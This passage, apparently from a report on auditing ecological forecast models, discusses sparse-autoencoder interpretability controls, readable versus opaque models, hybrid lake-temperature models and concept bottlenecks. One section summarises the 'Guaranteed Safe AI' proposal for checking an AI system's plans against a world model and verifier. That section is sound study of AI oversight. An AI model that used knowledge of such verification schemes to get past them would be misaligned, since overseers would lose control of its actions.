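Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders in fields close to ecological forecasting. *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (2026) uses them to label body traits in pictures of organisms, and *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies them to satellite embeddings.

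*Digging deeper* (2025) describes an earthworm model that would suit a first experiment. A neural network turns the conditions at each site into an "environmental embedding" that all species share, and each species has its own coefficients for responding to that embedding. An auditor could record the embedding, probe it for something like soil moisture, then alter the embedding and see which species' probabilities change.

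Weather models probably came first because they are easier to study this way. GraphCast's code and weights are public, and so are decades of global weather data to run through it. MacMillan and Ouellette needed at least 20 years of those data before their autoencoder stopped improving. Running the pond model on 300 ponds would give an auditor only 300 lists of numbers with which to fit an autoencoder, which has more than four million weights if it has 4,096 features for a 512-number layer. The auditor could add ponds from outside the district, but the model might behave differently there.

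Meteorologists also have detailed records of where each cyclone was, so they can label features, but ecologists rarely know where a disease was spreading or which ponds exchanged newts in a given year. GraphCast also shares Pangu-Weather's advantages, since it runs forward in steps and researchers can check the results against well-known physics. Some ecological forecasts, including INPE's decision trees, have no layers to inspect.

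Deep deforestation models have more in common with the weather case. ForestCast uses satellite tiles from across Southeast Asia, so an auditor with its weights could record the model's internal activity at millions of places and use road maps as labels. She could probe the version that received only past clearing to see whether it encodes the distance to the nearest road. If she found a feature that matched roads, and the predicted risk rose when she strengthened it, she would have evidence that the model had learned something like a road map from the pattern of clearing. She would also need to check the altered forecast, as MacMillan and Ouellette did with the hurricane's winds. For example, the risk should stay at zero wherever no forest is left to clear.

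## What inspecting learned representations cannot show

Suppose an auditor trains a sparse autoencoder on the pond model and finds a feature that is active wherever there is forest. To conclude that the model uses forest in its reasoning, she has to make several assumptions, any of which could be false. The feature must come from the pond model rather than the autoencoder, it must also represent forest at other ponds and in other years, and the forecast must depend on it. She also needs grounds to prefer this explanation to others and to believe that the autoencoder has not missed something more important.

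### Tidy features from a random dictionary

The directions of an autoencoder's features form its dictionary, and training normally sets them. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein examined how much this training matters. They used embeddings from AlphaEarth and TESSERA, which describe each ten-metre pixel of land with 64 and 128 numbers respectively. Their main autoencoders had 1,024 features, with about 16 active at each pixel. For comparison, they gave one autoencoder a fixed dictionary of random directions, so training could change only how it chose among them.

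The team sampled 210,000 patches of land around the world, each 640 metres wide, and kept about 100,000 of them for testing. Researchers who study language models often ask another language model to describe a feature from the text that activates it. There is no established equivalent for satellite pixels, so the team wrote its own protocol with three measures:

- Reconstruction is how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds the embedding with a given number of active features.
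- Spatial scale is the distance over which a feature's activity changes.
- Concept alignment is how well a feature matches published maps. The team took 14 maps of land cover, soils, roads and similar things, and sorted their classes into 20 groups, such as water and cropland. A feature was aligned with a group if it separated one of the group's classes from other land with an AUC of at least 0.65.

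These are the results for AlphaEarth:

| Measure | Trained dictionary | Random dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Features aligned with at most one group | 88% (94% in another design) | 89% |
| Features aligned with at least one group | 136 of 672 | 234 of 974 |
| Median distance over which activity changes | 20 to 33 km, depending on design | 23 km |
| Variation in the embedding left unexplained | 2.7% in the best design | 22% |

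A typical number in the original embedding was aligned with 12 of the 20 groups. The trained features were more specific than that, but so were the random dictionary's features, and to the same degree. Someone who compared the trained features only with the original embedding would therefore wrongly conclude that training had separated the concepts.

The reason is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a feature is active at a share a of forest pixels and nowhere else. A random forest pixel then has a higher activation than a random other pixel with probability a. Otherwise the two tie at zero, and a tie counts as half:

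AUC = a + (1 − a)/2 = 0.5 + a/2

To reach 0.65, the feature must be active at 30 percent of all forest pixels. With 16 of 1,024 features active at a time, the average feature is active at only 1.6 percent of pixels, so most features can't align with any common group, regardless of their directions. Of the trained features in the first row, 80 percent aligned with no group and only 8 percent aligned with exactly one.

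Training did improve reconstruction, reducing the unexplained variation to about an eighth on AlphaEarth and from 47 to 8.4 percent on TESSERA. But a direction can fit the embeddings well without representing anything an ecologist would name. Trained dictionaries also scored higher on whether the places that activate a feature look alike in satellite images, but on AlphaEarth the random dictionary achieved 83 to 87 percent of their gain over a feature that is equally active everywhere.

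Even a random dictionary works on real embeddings, so the auditor can't use the forest feature's tidiness as evidence that the model itself treats forest as a unit. If a random direction follows forest, though, the embedding must contain information about forest, and she can report that.

### Two uses that are not ready

Benson and colleagues also tried the features on two practical tasks. One was to find types of woody vegetation that global land-cover maps lump together. They picked three features by hand and looked up the climate of the 2,000 patches where each was most active. For one feature, 80 percent of the patches had a tropical rainforest climate, and for another, 91 percent had a subarctic or cool continental climate. The third was most active in dry savanna and shrubland.

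The best features from the random dictionary had 98 or 99 percent of their top patches in the matching climate zones, compared with 93 to 96 percent for the best trained features. The trained features' match with climate zones therefore does not show that the autoencoder learned vegetation types without labels. The team also used trained features to divide all forest patches into types. These types agreed with maps of biomes and natural vegetation about as well as random compact regions of the same size did. Climate and vegetation vary smoothly across the globe, so almost any compact region will match them fairly well.

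The trained features covered more of each climate zone and varied within a patch, while the random ones mostly marked where the patch was. But the largest trained features mainly encoded location too. A feature that an auditor identifies as "boreal forest" may therefore encode only a far northern location, and she would need field data to tell the difference.

The other task was to use distance from a prediction model's training data, as in the area-of-applicability method, to flag places where the model is likely to be wrong. The team ran 88 tests in which a model predicted tree canopy height in places or climates unlike those it was trained on. On AlphaEarth, distances between sparse features ranked the model's errors better than distances between the original embeddings in 77 of the 88 tests, but in only 41 of 88 for predictions of elevation. An untrained random code did about as well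 as the trained features on canopy height, ranking errors better than the original embeddings in 75 of the 88 tests.

The features showed no advantage for elevation when both distances were used to rank the same prediction model's errors. An earlier comparison had suggested that they helped with elevation too, in 70 of 104 cases, but it used each distance to rank a different model's errors. The model built on sparse features made larger errors, which were easier to rank. Benson and colleagues do not yet consider either use reliable enough for practice.

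### Random dictionaries in language models

The idea of the random dictionary came from work on language models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested autoencoders on synthetic data whose true directions were known. Each data point was a list of 100 numbers built from about 20 of 3,200 possible directions, some common and others rare. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43 percent.

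The team then compared trained autoencoders with partly random ones on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. In one test, they edited features to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language people in Paris speak.

| Test | Trained autoencoder | Best partly random version |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions of features predict their activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
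| Reading a concept from a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The editing result is weaker than it looks, though it is the most worrying one for an auditor because interventions are supposed to provide stronger evidence than matches. In the version that scored 0.73, training could move each direction as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A direction can then still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a true feature, while a random direction in this model would typically reach 0.02. When the directions were completely fixed, the editing score fell to about 0.56.

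The gap between trained and random versions also varied. In a later layer of the same model, their editing scores were 0.51 and 0.49. Across all the models and layers Korznikov and colleagues tested, trained autoencoders were significantly better in 20 of 30 editing comparisons and 21 of 30 concept-reading comparisons. The researchers criticize the usual scores but do not reject sparse autoencoders. An auditor can therefore learn little from a score of 0.90 until the builders also report a random version's score.

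### A feature whose role changes

A feature may match forest in one district and something else in another. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) looked for this kind of change in Walrus, the foundation model for fluids in which other researchers had found a direction for vortices. They trained an autoencoder with 22,528 features on one middle layer and applied it to simulations of shear flow.

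With so many features, they needed a way to choose which to examine. They used enstrophy, a measure of how much a fluid is swirling:

E = ∫ |ω|² dx

Here ω is the vorticity, or local spin, and the integral adds up its square over the whole area. For each feature, they calculated the rank correlation between its total activity and the enstrophy over a simulation. The highest correlation was 0.85. To estimate what chance would produce, they shuffled the enstrophy values 100 times and set a significance threshold of 0.30. About 10 percent of the features exceeded it according to the main text, or 6 percent according to a figure caption. Both percentages amount to more than a thousand features, so exceeding the threshold does little to distinguish any one of them.

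Shuffling probably made the threshold too lenient. Enstrophy changes smoothly and tends to fall during these simulations, as friction damps the swirling. Any feature that also fades during the run will correlate with it, whatever the feature represents. Shuffling removes this shared trend, so the threshold reflects only the correlation expected between unrelated data without a trend.

A standard approximation shows how much this can matter. If each value in two unrelated series has a correlation of φ with the value before it, the typical size of a chance correlation over n steps is

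√[ (1/n) · (1 + φ²)/(1 − φ²) ]

Over 100 steps, the typical chance correlation between two unrelated series is 0.10 if successive steps are uncorrelated (φ = 0), as they are after shuffling. If the series are smooth (φ = 0.9), it is 0.31, because the 100 steps contain only about as much information as 10 independent ones. A threshold of 0.30 would then be no higher than an ordinary chance correlation, and even a correlation of 0.85 could occur by chance several times among 22,528 features.

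A better test would correlate each feature in one simulation with the enstrophy of a different one. Both flows calm down over time, so this shows how much correlation a shared trend can produce alone. The pond auditor has the same problem if forest cover and newts have both declined for twenty years. Neighbouring ponds also resemble each other, which creates the same problem in space, so she should compare her forest feature with smooth random maps rather than shuffled ponds.

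Rosenfeld and Sonnewald then compared where the features were active in three simulations with different fluid properties. Early on, the ten features that ranked highest across all simulations had very similar patterns in two of them. One was active in the same vertical bands in both. The similarity did not last as the flows developed. In the third simulation, even the features chosen for it had no coherent pattern.

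They judged the patterns by eye and acknowledge that the instability could come from their autoencoder, from looking at only one layer, or from how they ranked the features. The vortex direction that Fear and colleagues found in Walrus did carry over to other physical systems. The two results are compatible. That direction came from a different part of the model, and pushing a model along a direction can produce vortices in many settings even if no single feature tracks vortices in ordinary runs.

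An auditor should test a learned feature for forest by fixing its label and activation threshold in one valley, then scoring it in another valley and in different years. If the forecast is for 2030, the auditor should also score the feature in the hottest and driest years on record, since those are the closest available substitute for future conditions.

### Information the model does not use

A feature can follow forest perfectly everywhere and still have no effect on the forecast. Suppose the last layer of the pond model contains two numbers, h₁ for forest and h₂ for isolation, and the model calculates

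p = σ(0 · h₁ − 1.5 · h₂ + 1)

A probe could read forest from h₁ with perfect accuracy even though the model multiplies h₁ by zero and so doesn't use it. A model is especially likely to contain unused information when its builders start from someone else's embeddings. AlphaEarth's embeddings contain whatever helped its developers reconstruct radar, climate and elevation data, and a small newt model may ignore most of it. The study by Benson and colleagues describes the embeddings, so it can't show which of their information a forecast depends on.

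In a deep network, the auditor can't simply look for a weight of zero, because later layers may combine the forest feature with others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on interpreting models, points out that feature analysis describes a model's internal activity in isolation, while many behaviours arise from components that interact across layers. Researchers therefore try to trace circuits, sets of connected components that together produce a behaviour.

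A simpler test is to weaken the forest feature, as researchers did with GraphCast's cyclone feature, and compare the effect on the forecast with that of equally large changes in random directions. The auditor can also replace the woodland in the satellite image with grassland. If the image edit and the feature edit change the forecast by similar amounts at the same ponds, she has good evidence that the model uses this feature to respond to woodland. If the image edit lowers the probability by 0.30 and the feature edit lowers it by only 0.02, most of the model's response to woodland does not depend on this feature.

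### Several explanations for the same forecast

More than one explanation may pass these tests. Suppose newts do well in ponds that are either shaded or deep, but not both, because ponds with neither get too hot and ponds with both stay too cold. A model could count the cooling factors and give a high probability if there is exactly one. Or it could check whether the pond is shaded and shallow, or sunny and deep. Both procedures give the same answer for every pond.

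Inspecting a network's internals may not identify a single explanation of its behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks that had learned simple logical rules and were small enough for the team to list every candidate explanation. In every case, more than one explanation met the field's own standards. Different circuits within a network could reproduce its behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed tests based on interventions, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

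Large models have far more components from which to build a rival explanation, and nobody can list all the candidates, although having to handle many tasks might in principle constrain these models more. Liu and colleagues trained just five autoencoders on GraphCast and got five different cyclone features.

This ambiguity matters when the explanations predict different forecasts for conditions that nobody has tested, like the two temperature models that agreed on all past surveys and diverged under warming. If they predict the same forecast for every possible pond, a planner does not need to know which is right. Méloux and colleagues refer to a framework that requires an explanation to meet several complementary criteria. An auditor can also report only what the remaining explanations have in common. In the example, she could safely write that the model depends on both shade and depth, and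 that the effect of each depends on the other.

### What the autoencoder leaves out

The best autoencoder for AlphaEarth left 2.7 percent of the variation in the embeddings unexplained, and that remainder could include everything about the ponds that newts depend on. Differences between patches account for 91 percent of the variation, and the autoencoder reduces its error most by describing such large differences. If one pixel in a thousand contains a pond, and pond pixels vary about as much as others, an autoencoder that lost all information about ponds would leave only an extra 0.1 percent of the variation unexplained.

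*Sanity Checks* supports this with synthetic data, from which its autoencoders recovered mainly the most common directions. Embeddings from OlmoEarth, another foundation model for satellite images, are also harder to reconstruct. An autoencoder explained only 65 percent of their variation with the same 16 active features, and 87 percent with 192.

To find out whether the missing part matters, the auditor can replace the pond model's internal numbers with the autoencoder's rebuilt version and run the rest of the model. If a pond's probability stays at 0.15, the features were enough to produce that forecast. If it jumps to 0.40, something outside the features kept the probability low, and an explanation based on the features alone is incomplete. She should check individual ponds, because an average over the district could hide such a jump.

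Another problem is that four fifths of the trained features in the first row of the AlphaEarth table aligned with no concept group, which leaves them without a name. Some may correspond to something real that the maps lack, such as a type of wet grassland. Others may correspond to faults in the satellite data or to nothing a person would recognise. In the random dictionary, 76 percent of features were also unaligned, so the large number of unaligned trained features is not a sign of hidden discoveries.

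An auditor can't investigate hundreds of unnamed features, so she should start with those that change the forecast most when she weakens them. For each one, she could send surveyors to thirty places where the feature is active and thirty similar places nearby where it isn't, without telling them which are which. If they consistently find damp ground under the trees at the active places, the model may have learned something useful about newts. If they find no difference on the ground but the active places all lie along the edge of a satellite image, she has found a fault. If neither pattern appears, she should report that the forecast depends on something she could not identify, which is more useful to a planner than a list of well-named features with little effect.

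### Whether ecology is harder than physics

Researchers who altered the hurricane in GraphCast could check the result against physical laws, but no comparable law specifies how much the probability of newts should rise when the woodland around a pond doubles. So an auditor who strengthens the forest feature and sees the probability rise from 0.3 to 0.5 can't tell whether 0.5 is right, or even possible.

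Ecology has some strict numerical rules. For example, a pond can gain only so many newts in a year, and every newt that arrives at one pond must have left another. An auditor can use such rules to test a model that forecasts numbers and movements, but they hardly constrain the pond model because it produces only probabilities.

Even in physics, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald could not match Walrus's features to familiar physical quantities, although they knew the exact equations of their fluid. They describe equations, symmetries and conserved quantities as only partial reference points. Auditors can use these to rule out an altered forecast that is physically impossible, but a possible forecast may still have come from reasoning that nobody has identified. The laws are more useful for finding errors in the output. A one-step forecast from Walrus looked the same as the true simulation, but a breakdown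 of its energy by scale revealed too little medium-sized structure and too much fine detail. Ecologists rarely know the correct value of a summary like this.

Ecologists can partly make up for this with field experiments. They could remove the fish from half of a set of ponds and compare the change in newts with the change the model predicts. Such an experiment takes years, and it tests the prediction more directly than it tests the internal feature. On balance, it is harder for an auditor to judge whether an altered forecast is realistic in ecology than in physics. But the Walrus study gives little reason to think that physicists have a large advantage in working out what a feature means.

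### Controls an auditor should require

Developers who claim that their model uses the concept of forest in its reasoning should provide the results of these controls or give auditors enough access to run them.

| Assumption behind the claim | Control | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The feature comes from what the model learned | Repeat the search with a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity, and with an untrained copy of the model | Either one gives a forest feature that scores as well |
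| The feature does not depend on one training run | Train several autoencoders from different random starts | The match disappears or splits among several features |
| The match is better than chance | Search all the features for matches to smooth random maps, or to a series with a similar trend | The best of these matches is just as good |
| The feature means forest elsewhere | Fix the label and threshold, then test other valleys and years | The score falls sharply |
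| The forecast depends on the feature | Weaken it, compare with equal pushes in random directions, and edit the wood out of the image | The forecast barely moves, random pushes have the same effect, or the two edits disagree |
| Rival explanations fit worse | Name a likely rival, such as elevation or region, and test ponds where the two differ | The rival predicts the model's response as well or better |
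| Nothing important is missing | Run the model on the autoencoder's rebuilt numbers | The probability for the disputed pond changes |

Auditors can use an untrained copy of the model to identify patterns that come from the inputs, like the daily and seasonal cycles in the untrained GraphCast. To check whether a pattern depends on the directions that the autoencoder learned, they can use a random dictionary instead. A foundation model's developer may refuse to provide an untrained copy, but anyone with the embeddings can make a random dictionary.

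Auditors can usually afford to include the random dictionary. In the study by Benson and colleagues, a typical training run on AlphaEarth took 22 minutes on a single graphics processor. The field visits and the tests in other valleys cost far more, so the auditor should run the computer checks first and drop features that fail them.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend reporting the gap between trained and random versions separately for each measure, rather than as a single pass or fail. This suits an audit because different results support different claims. If the forest feature still tracks forest in other valleys but weakening it leaves the forecast unchanged, the auditor can tell the planners that the model's internal numbers contain information about forest, but not that this information is a reason for the forecast.

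## Using models whose reasoning can be read directly

An auditor could skip most of these controls if the planners used a model that she could read. Suppose they calculated the probability of newts, p, from a short formula:

L = 1 − 0.9·D + 1.5·W − 2·F

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Here D is the distance in kilometres to the nearest pond occupied by newts, W is the share of the surroundings under woodland, and F is 1 if the pond has fish and 0 if it doesn't. For a pond with fish, 2 km from the nearest occupied pond and with 40 percent woodland, L is −2.2 and p is about 0.10. Without the fish, p would be 0.45. Because the formula is the whole calculation, a resident can see how much the fish matter without a separate explanation, and can check whether the pond has any.

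### The case against explaining opaque models

The best-known argument for using such models comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the opaque one, and begins by arguing that this imitation can't be completely faithful. If it reproduced the whole calculation, nobody would need the original. If it matches the original in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong in the rest, and users can't tell which cases those are.

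An imitation can also match the original model's predictions while relying on different variables. ProPublica journalists approximated COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending, with a model that included race. They concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

She adds that many explanations leave out too much. In one of her examples, a heatmap of the pixels that led a network to label an image a husky looks almost the same as the heatmap for the label "flute."

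Opaque models also make it hard to add outside information. If someone released fish into a pond last month, a planner with the formula can subtract 2 from L. With an opaque model, she may not know whether the forecast already accounts for fish through another input.

Complicated models also make mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks have an independent 1 percent chance of getting each entry wrong, about 73 percent of the forms will contain at least one error.

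Rudin's criticism of models that imitate another model applies less to experiments on the original model. If an auditor changes the shade value entered for a pond and the forecast rises by 0.2, she has observed how the model itself responds, though only in that case.

Rudin disputes the common objection that readable models are less accurate, at least for data that already consist of meaningful quantities. Three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted reoffending in a Florida county as well as COMPAS, a proprietary model. When she worked on failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Her team improved performance more by using readable results to find and correct faults in the data.

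She also gives a general reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. A limited dataset usually fits many different models almost equally well, and the larger and more varied this group is, the more likely it is to include a readable one. But when many models fit the data, an auditor can conclude less from reading one of them. The two temperature models that gave the same predictions for every past survey were both one-line formulas, yet they gave different predictions for a warmer future.

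### Simple and deep models on ecological data

Ecological studies that compare simpler models with more complex ones give mixed results, and often both models are opaque. The simpler model is often a random forest, whose hundreds of trees nobody can read.

*Ecology and Diversity of Urban Drosophila Species Communities* compares four kinds of model for seven fruit fly species, using 222 samples from in and around Vienna. One kind, a generalized additive model, can be read directly because it adds together a separate curve for each input, and anyone can plot and inspect those curves. Random forests scored best on test data for five species and the additive model for only one, but the additive model overfitted least, by an average of 6.8 percent compared with 14.9 percent for random forests. The study had 58 environmental predictors, and an additive model with 58 curves would be tedious to read.

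In *A novel hybrid model for species distribution prediction using neural networks*, a neural network did better than a generalized linear model, which has the same form as the newt formula, for 12 of 23 species. The network did better than random forests for only about five species.

Deep models have a clearer advantage when they can learn from many species at once. *Multispecies deep learning using citizen science data* ranked 2,465 plant species from best to worst fit for each place where a volunteer had recorded one of them. The recorded species had a median rank of 71 to 73 with deep networks and 169 with separate models for each species. The test records also came from volunteers, so some of the networks' lead may come from learning where people go and which plants they like to record.

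Arens, van Tiel and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, avoided this problem by training models on about 90 million occurrence records and testing them on 53,336 expert vegetation plots. Across 5,771 plant species, random forests and deep models did best overall. Deep models did better for rarely recorded species, but only after the researchers corrected for uneven sampling, and had no consistent advantage for well-sampled species.

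The opaque model's advantage for seldom-recorded species may not extend to a protected newt, because Arens and colleagues included only plants found in at least 30 of the test plots, which left out the very rarest species. They also didn't remove training records from the squares that contained test plots. Their results therefore describe how well models map plants today and give little information about forecasts for 2030.

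### Process-based models

Ecologists have long had a readable alternative in process-based models. An auditor can take the pond equation from earlier, N(t+1) = s·N(t) + r·N(t) + a, and compare the survival rate s with field studies. She can ask why the builders assumed ten arrivals a year, then rerun the model with two, or with none to see whether the population survives without them. She can interpret each result directly because each symbol stands for something surveyors can measure.

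This advantage shrinks as the model grows. A pond with twenty species has 190 pairs that might interact, and field studies may cover only a few. The Madingley model, introduced in 2013, belongs to a class of models meant to represent all life on Earth. Gardiner and colleagues report that few ecologists have adopted such models, partly because their builders must specify vast numbers of relationships.

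*Black Boxes and the Role of Modeling in Environmental Policy Making* (2021) argues that process-based models have become so complex that they too resemble black boxes, especially to policymakers and others without special training. The paper recommends involving these people in the modelling. In one European project, fishers marked where they expected unwanted catches, and a model combined their knowledge with observed data to produce maps. The mathematics remained opaque to the fishers, but they could see that the modellers had used their knowledge.

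Helping to build a model may give people good reason to trust the modellers, and fishers can correct errors that a modeller would miss. But it is a poor substitute for an audit, because the people who helped are no longer outsiders. An outside auditor of a large process-based model has to run experiments much as she would with a learned model, though she has the advantage of being able to switch off one named process at a time.

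### Lake models that combine equations and learning

A hybrid model combines known equations with a learned part. The best-studied ecological example predicts lake temperature, which affects fish growth and survival. In *Physics-Guided Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery*, Jia, Willard and colleagues (2020) built such a model for Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. Its neural network predicts the water temperature at each depth from the weather, using a memory of earlier days.

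The researchers used a law that any lake must obey. If more heat enters than leaves, the lake's total heat has to rise by the difference:

ΔU = F_in − F_out

U is the heat stored in the lake, which they calculated from the predicted temperatures at all depths. F_in and F_out are the heat flowing in and out. During training, they penalised the network both for wrong temperatures and for breaking this balance:

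Loss = temperature error + λ · energy error

The setting λ determines how much weight the energy balance gets. The researchers ignored imbalances of up to 24 watts per square metre because their heat calculation leaves out some minor processes. The energy penalty needs no temperature measurements, so it also guides the network on days when nobody measured the lake.

Before training the network on real measurements, they also trained it to imitate the General Lake Model, a process-based model, run with its default settings. The table shows the typical error in °C over a test period of more than eleven years, for different amounts of training data.

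| Model | 16 measurements | About 160 | 8,037 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Lake Model, adjusted to the lake | 2.62 | 2.42 | 1.84 |
| Neural network alone | 4.62 | 2.31 | 1.49 |
| Network with energy penalty | 4.11 | 2.15 | 1.47 |
| Network with energy penalty and head start | 2.06 | 1.59 | 1.38 |

With few measurements, the network alone was much worse than the process-based model, while the full hybrid was better than both. Most of that gain came from the head start. However, the adjusted process-based model had smaller errors than the hybrid in the top six metres.

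*Process-guided deep learning predictions of lake water temperature* (2019) reports a test of the same design on 68 lakes. The median error was 1.65°C for the hybrid, 1.78°C for a network alone and 2.03°C for the process-based model, although one of the simpler models did better in a few lakes. In two lakes studied closely, the hybrid did best only if the simulations it was first trained on covered more varied conditions than the real training data. Builders who want a forecast for a warmer climate should therefore simulate years hotter than any yet measured. Outsiders can check the scores because the evaluation data for all the lakes are public in *Process-guided deep learning water temperature predictions*.

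An auditor can test the energy balance without looking inside the network, using the predicted temperatures, the weather data and the shape of the lake. The hybrid may fail this test, because the penalty only discourages violations. Jia and colleagues found that their hybrid kept the balance better than the network alone but worse than the adjusted process-based model.

A forecast can pass a check on total heat and still be physically wrong. If a model put water at 10°C on top of an equally large layer at 20°C, the lake would contain almost the same heat as with the layers reversed, but the warmer water is less dense and should be on top. An auditor could catch this error with the known relationship between temperature, density and depth, which an earlier hybrid model, *Physics-guided Neural Networks (PGNN)* (2017), used as its constraint.

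Both rules restrict what the network can plausibly predict, but they don't show why it predicts 14°C rather than 16°C. Builders could make more of the reasoning visible by keeping the pond equation and using a network only to estimate the survival rate s from each year's weather. If the network gave 95 percent survival in a severe drought, an ecologist could dispute that number directly. *Inferring processes within dynamic forest models using hybrid modeling* (2025) applies hybrid modelling to forests, so the approach is not limited to physical quantities like temperature.

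### Models that predict through named concepts

Developers who start from satellite images can use a concept bottleneck model, which converts each image into familiar terms before making a prediction. One network turns the image of a pond into a short list of features, such as canopy cover, pond area and the presence of reeds. A simple formula then calculates the probability from that list alone.

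An auditor can check the model's canopy estimates separately from the formula that uses them to make the forecast. She can visit thirty ponds, measure the canopy at each and compare her measurements with the model's estimates. If the model gives 80 percent canopy for a pond in open grassland, she has found an error, and she can put the measured value into the formula to see what the forecast should have been.

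She also has to check that the network's numbers represent only what their labels describe. If the builders trained the network and the formula together, small differences in "canopy cover" could encode something else, such as which valley the pond is in. To test for this, she puts her field measurements into the formula in place of the network's numbers. If the forecasts become much less accurate, the network's numbers probably contained extra information that helped the model, unless her measurements were poor.

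Rudin describes a related design for identifying birds. The network compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and adds up the similarities to choose a species. These comparisons are the calculation itself, and such networks have been about as accurate as the opaque networks they were based on. But the network learns what counts as similar, so a person can see which two throats it matched but not whether it matched them by colour or by lighting.

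A list of concepts can also leave out something important. If newts depend on damp ground under the trees and nobody put that on the list, the model can't use it in a way that auditors could see from the listed concepts.

### When the ecology is poorly known

People can write down the energy balance of a lake because physicists know it, but ecologists have much less to write down. According to Gardiner and colleagues, ecologists have several major theories that use different variables and are hard to combine, and ecologists still debate whether universal causal laws govern ecology.

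A readable ecological model can still be wrong. Even in the lake, where the physics is well known, the General Lake Model with its default settings was off by 2.95°C. Anyone could inspect its equations, but the researchers needed measurements to find the size of the error.

A readable model is still useful when knowledge is poor. Suppose the newt formula gives woodland a positive weight because surveyors searched woodland ponds more thoroughly. An ecologist who knows how they searched can see the weight, suspect the cause and ask the builders to correct for search effort. A court can compare the formula with the planners' stated reasons. When a survey contradicts the forecast, people can see which assumption to reconsider.

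People may accept a formula because it looks sensible, so an auditor should give it the same accuracy tests as an opaque model and require evidence for each weight that affects the decision.

### Checking an AI system's plans against a world model

Some AI-safety researchers want an inspectable world model for another purpose, to check an AI system's planned actions before it takes them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a design with three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions would affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI system itself can remain opaque, because outsiders would examine the world model and the specification instead.

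Suppose an AI system plans where to build houses in the newt district. The specification could require at least a 95 percent probability that newts will still occupy 40 ponds in 2040. The verifier would reject any plan that failed this test in the world model.

The proposal assumes that people can define acceptable effects precisely and that the world model covers every relevant consequence, erring on the side of caution where necessary. The rule about 40 ponds is precise enough. But one of the paper's examples is an AI that stabilises the climate without compromising the health of the ecosystem, and nobody can verify that until someone decides which species count and how many of each are enough.

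The world model is an even harder problem. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unable to write accurate enough models of sensitive ecosystems by hand, and suggest using machine learning to help build them. They rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would offer. An opaque learned simulator is level 1, causal models that human experts have fully audited are level 3, and models proven consistent with the laws of physics are level 4. Level 3 is probably the most anyone can hope for with an ecosystem, and the experts auditing the model would have the same gaps in knowledge as the newt auditor.

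The paper answers the objection that the world is too complex by including the world model's own uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that it shows to be safe for n steps will really be safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With a 5 percent chance of error each year, the chance of no error is at least 81 percent over four years, but this lower bound falls to 36 percent over twenty. Someone also has to justify the 5 percent, which is difficult if a new disease could arrive at any time.

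Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This is less convincing for ecosystems, because an AI can drain a wetland without being able to predict what will die. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. For a poorly understood ecosystem, a cautious model would have to allow for a very wide range of outcomes, so the verifier might approve few plans other than leaving the ponds alone.

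### Choosing between a readable model and a more accurate one

Rudin suggests that lawmakers could ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. She also suggests a milder rule requiring anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are. A planning authority could write the milder rule into the contract for the pond model. The builders would then have to make a serious attempt at a readable version and test both models on the same ponds.

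The comparison should cover the period that the decision depends on. *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (2024) recommends that comparisons of several models report each model's forecast horizon relative to a reference forecast. If the horizon is three years for the opaque model and two for the readable one, neither model's score is a reason to use it to forecast 2030.

If both models have skill at the right distance, the authority should compare the decisions they would lead to. Suppose that in a test on 300 ponds, using the opaque model would have opened 12 ponds occupied by newts to building, and using the readable one would have opened 15. A gap of three ponds could easily be chance, so the authority would give up very little by choosing the model that residents can check. If the numbers were 12 and 40, insisting on the readable model could open 28 more occupied ponds to building.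 The authority would then have good reason to use the opaque model, provided the authority gives an auditor full access and surveys each pond before anyone builds there.

The authority can also use both kinds of model. Rudin accepts that opaque models can help people explore data and find out what accuracy is possible. If the formula gives a pond a probability of 0.10 and the opaque model gives it 0.70, the authority can send surveyors there first. If they keep finding newts at such ponds, the formula's builders can look for what the ponds have in common and add it.

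## Outside audits of ecological forecasts and the replies to them

Outsiders have audited forecasts of polar bear numbers, estimates of fish stocks and predictions of deforestation, and other scientists responded each time. None of these audits examined a learned model. The nearest equivalent is Ploton and colleagues' coordinates test of a learned map of soil nematodes, but that map described present conditions. The three disputes are still useful to someone auditing the pond model because she will face the same arguments, which were mostly about data, assumptions and fair comparisons.

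### The polar bear audit

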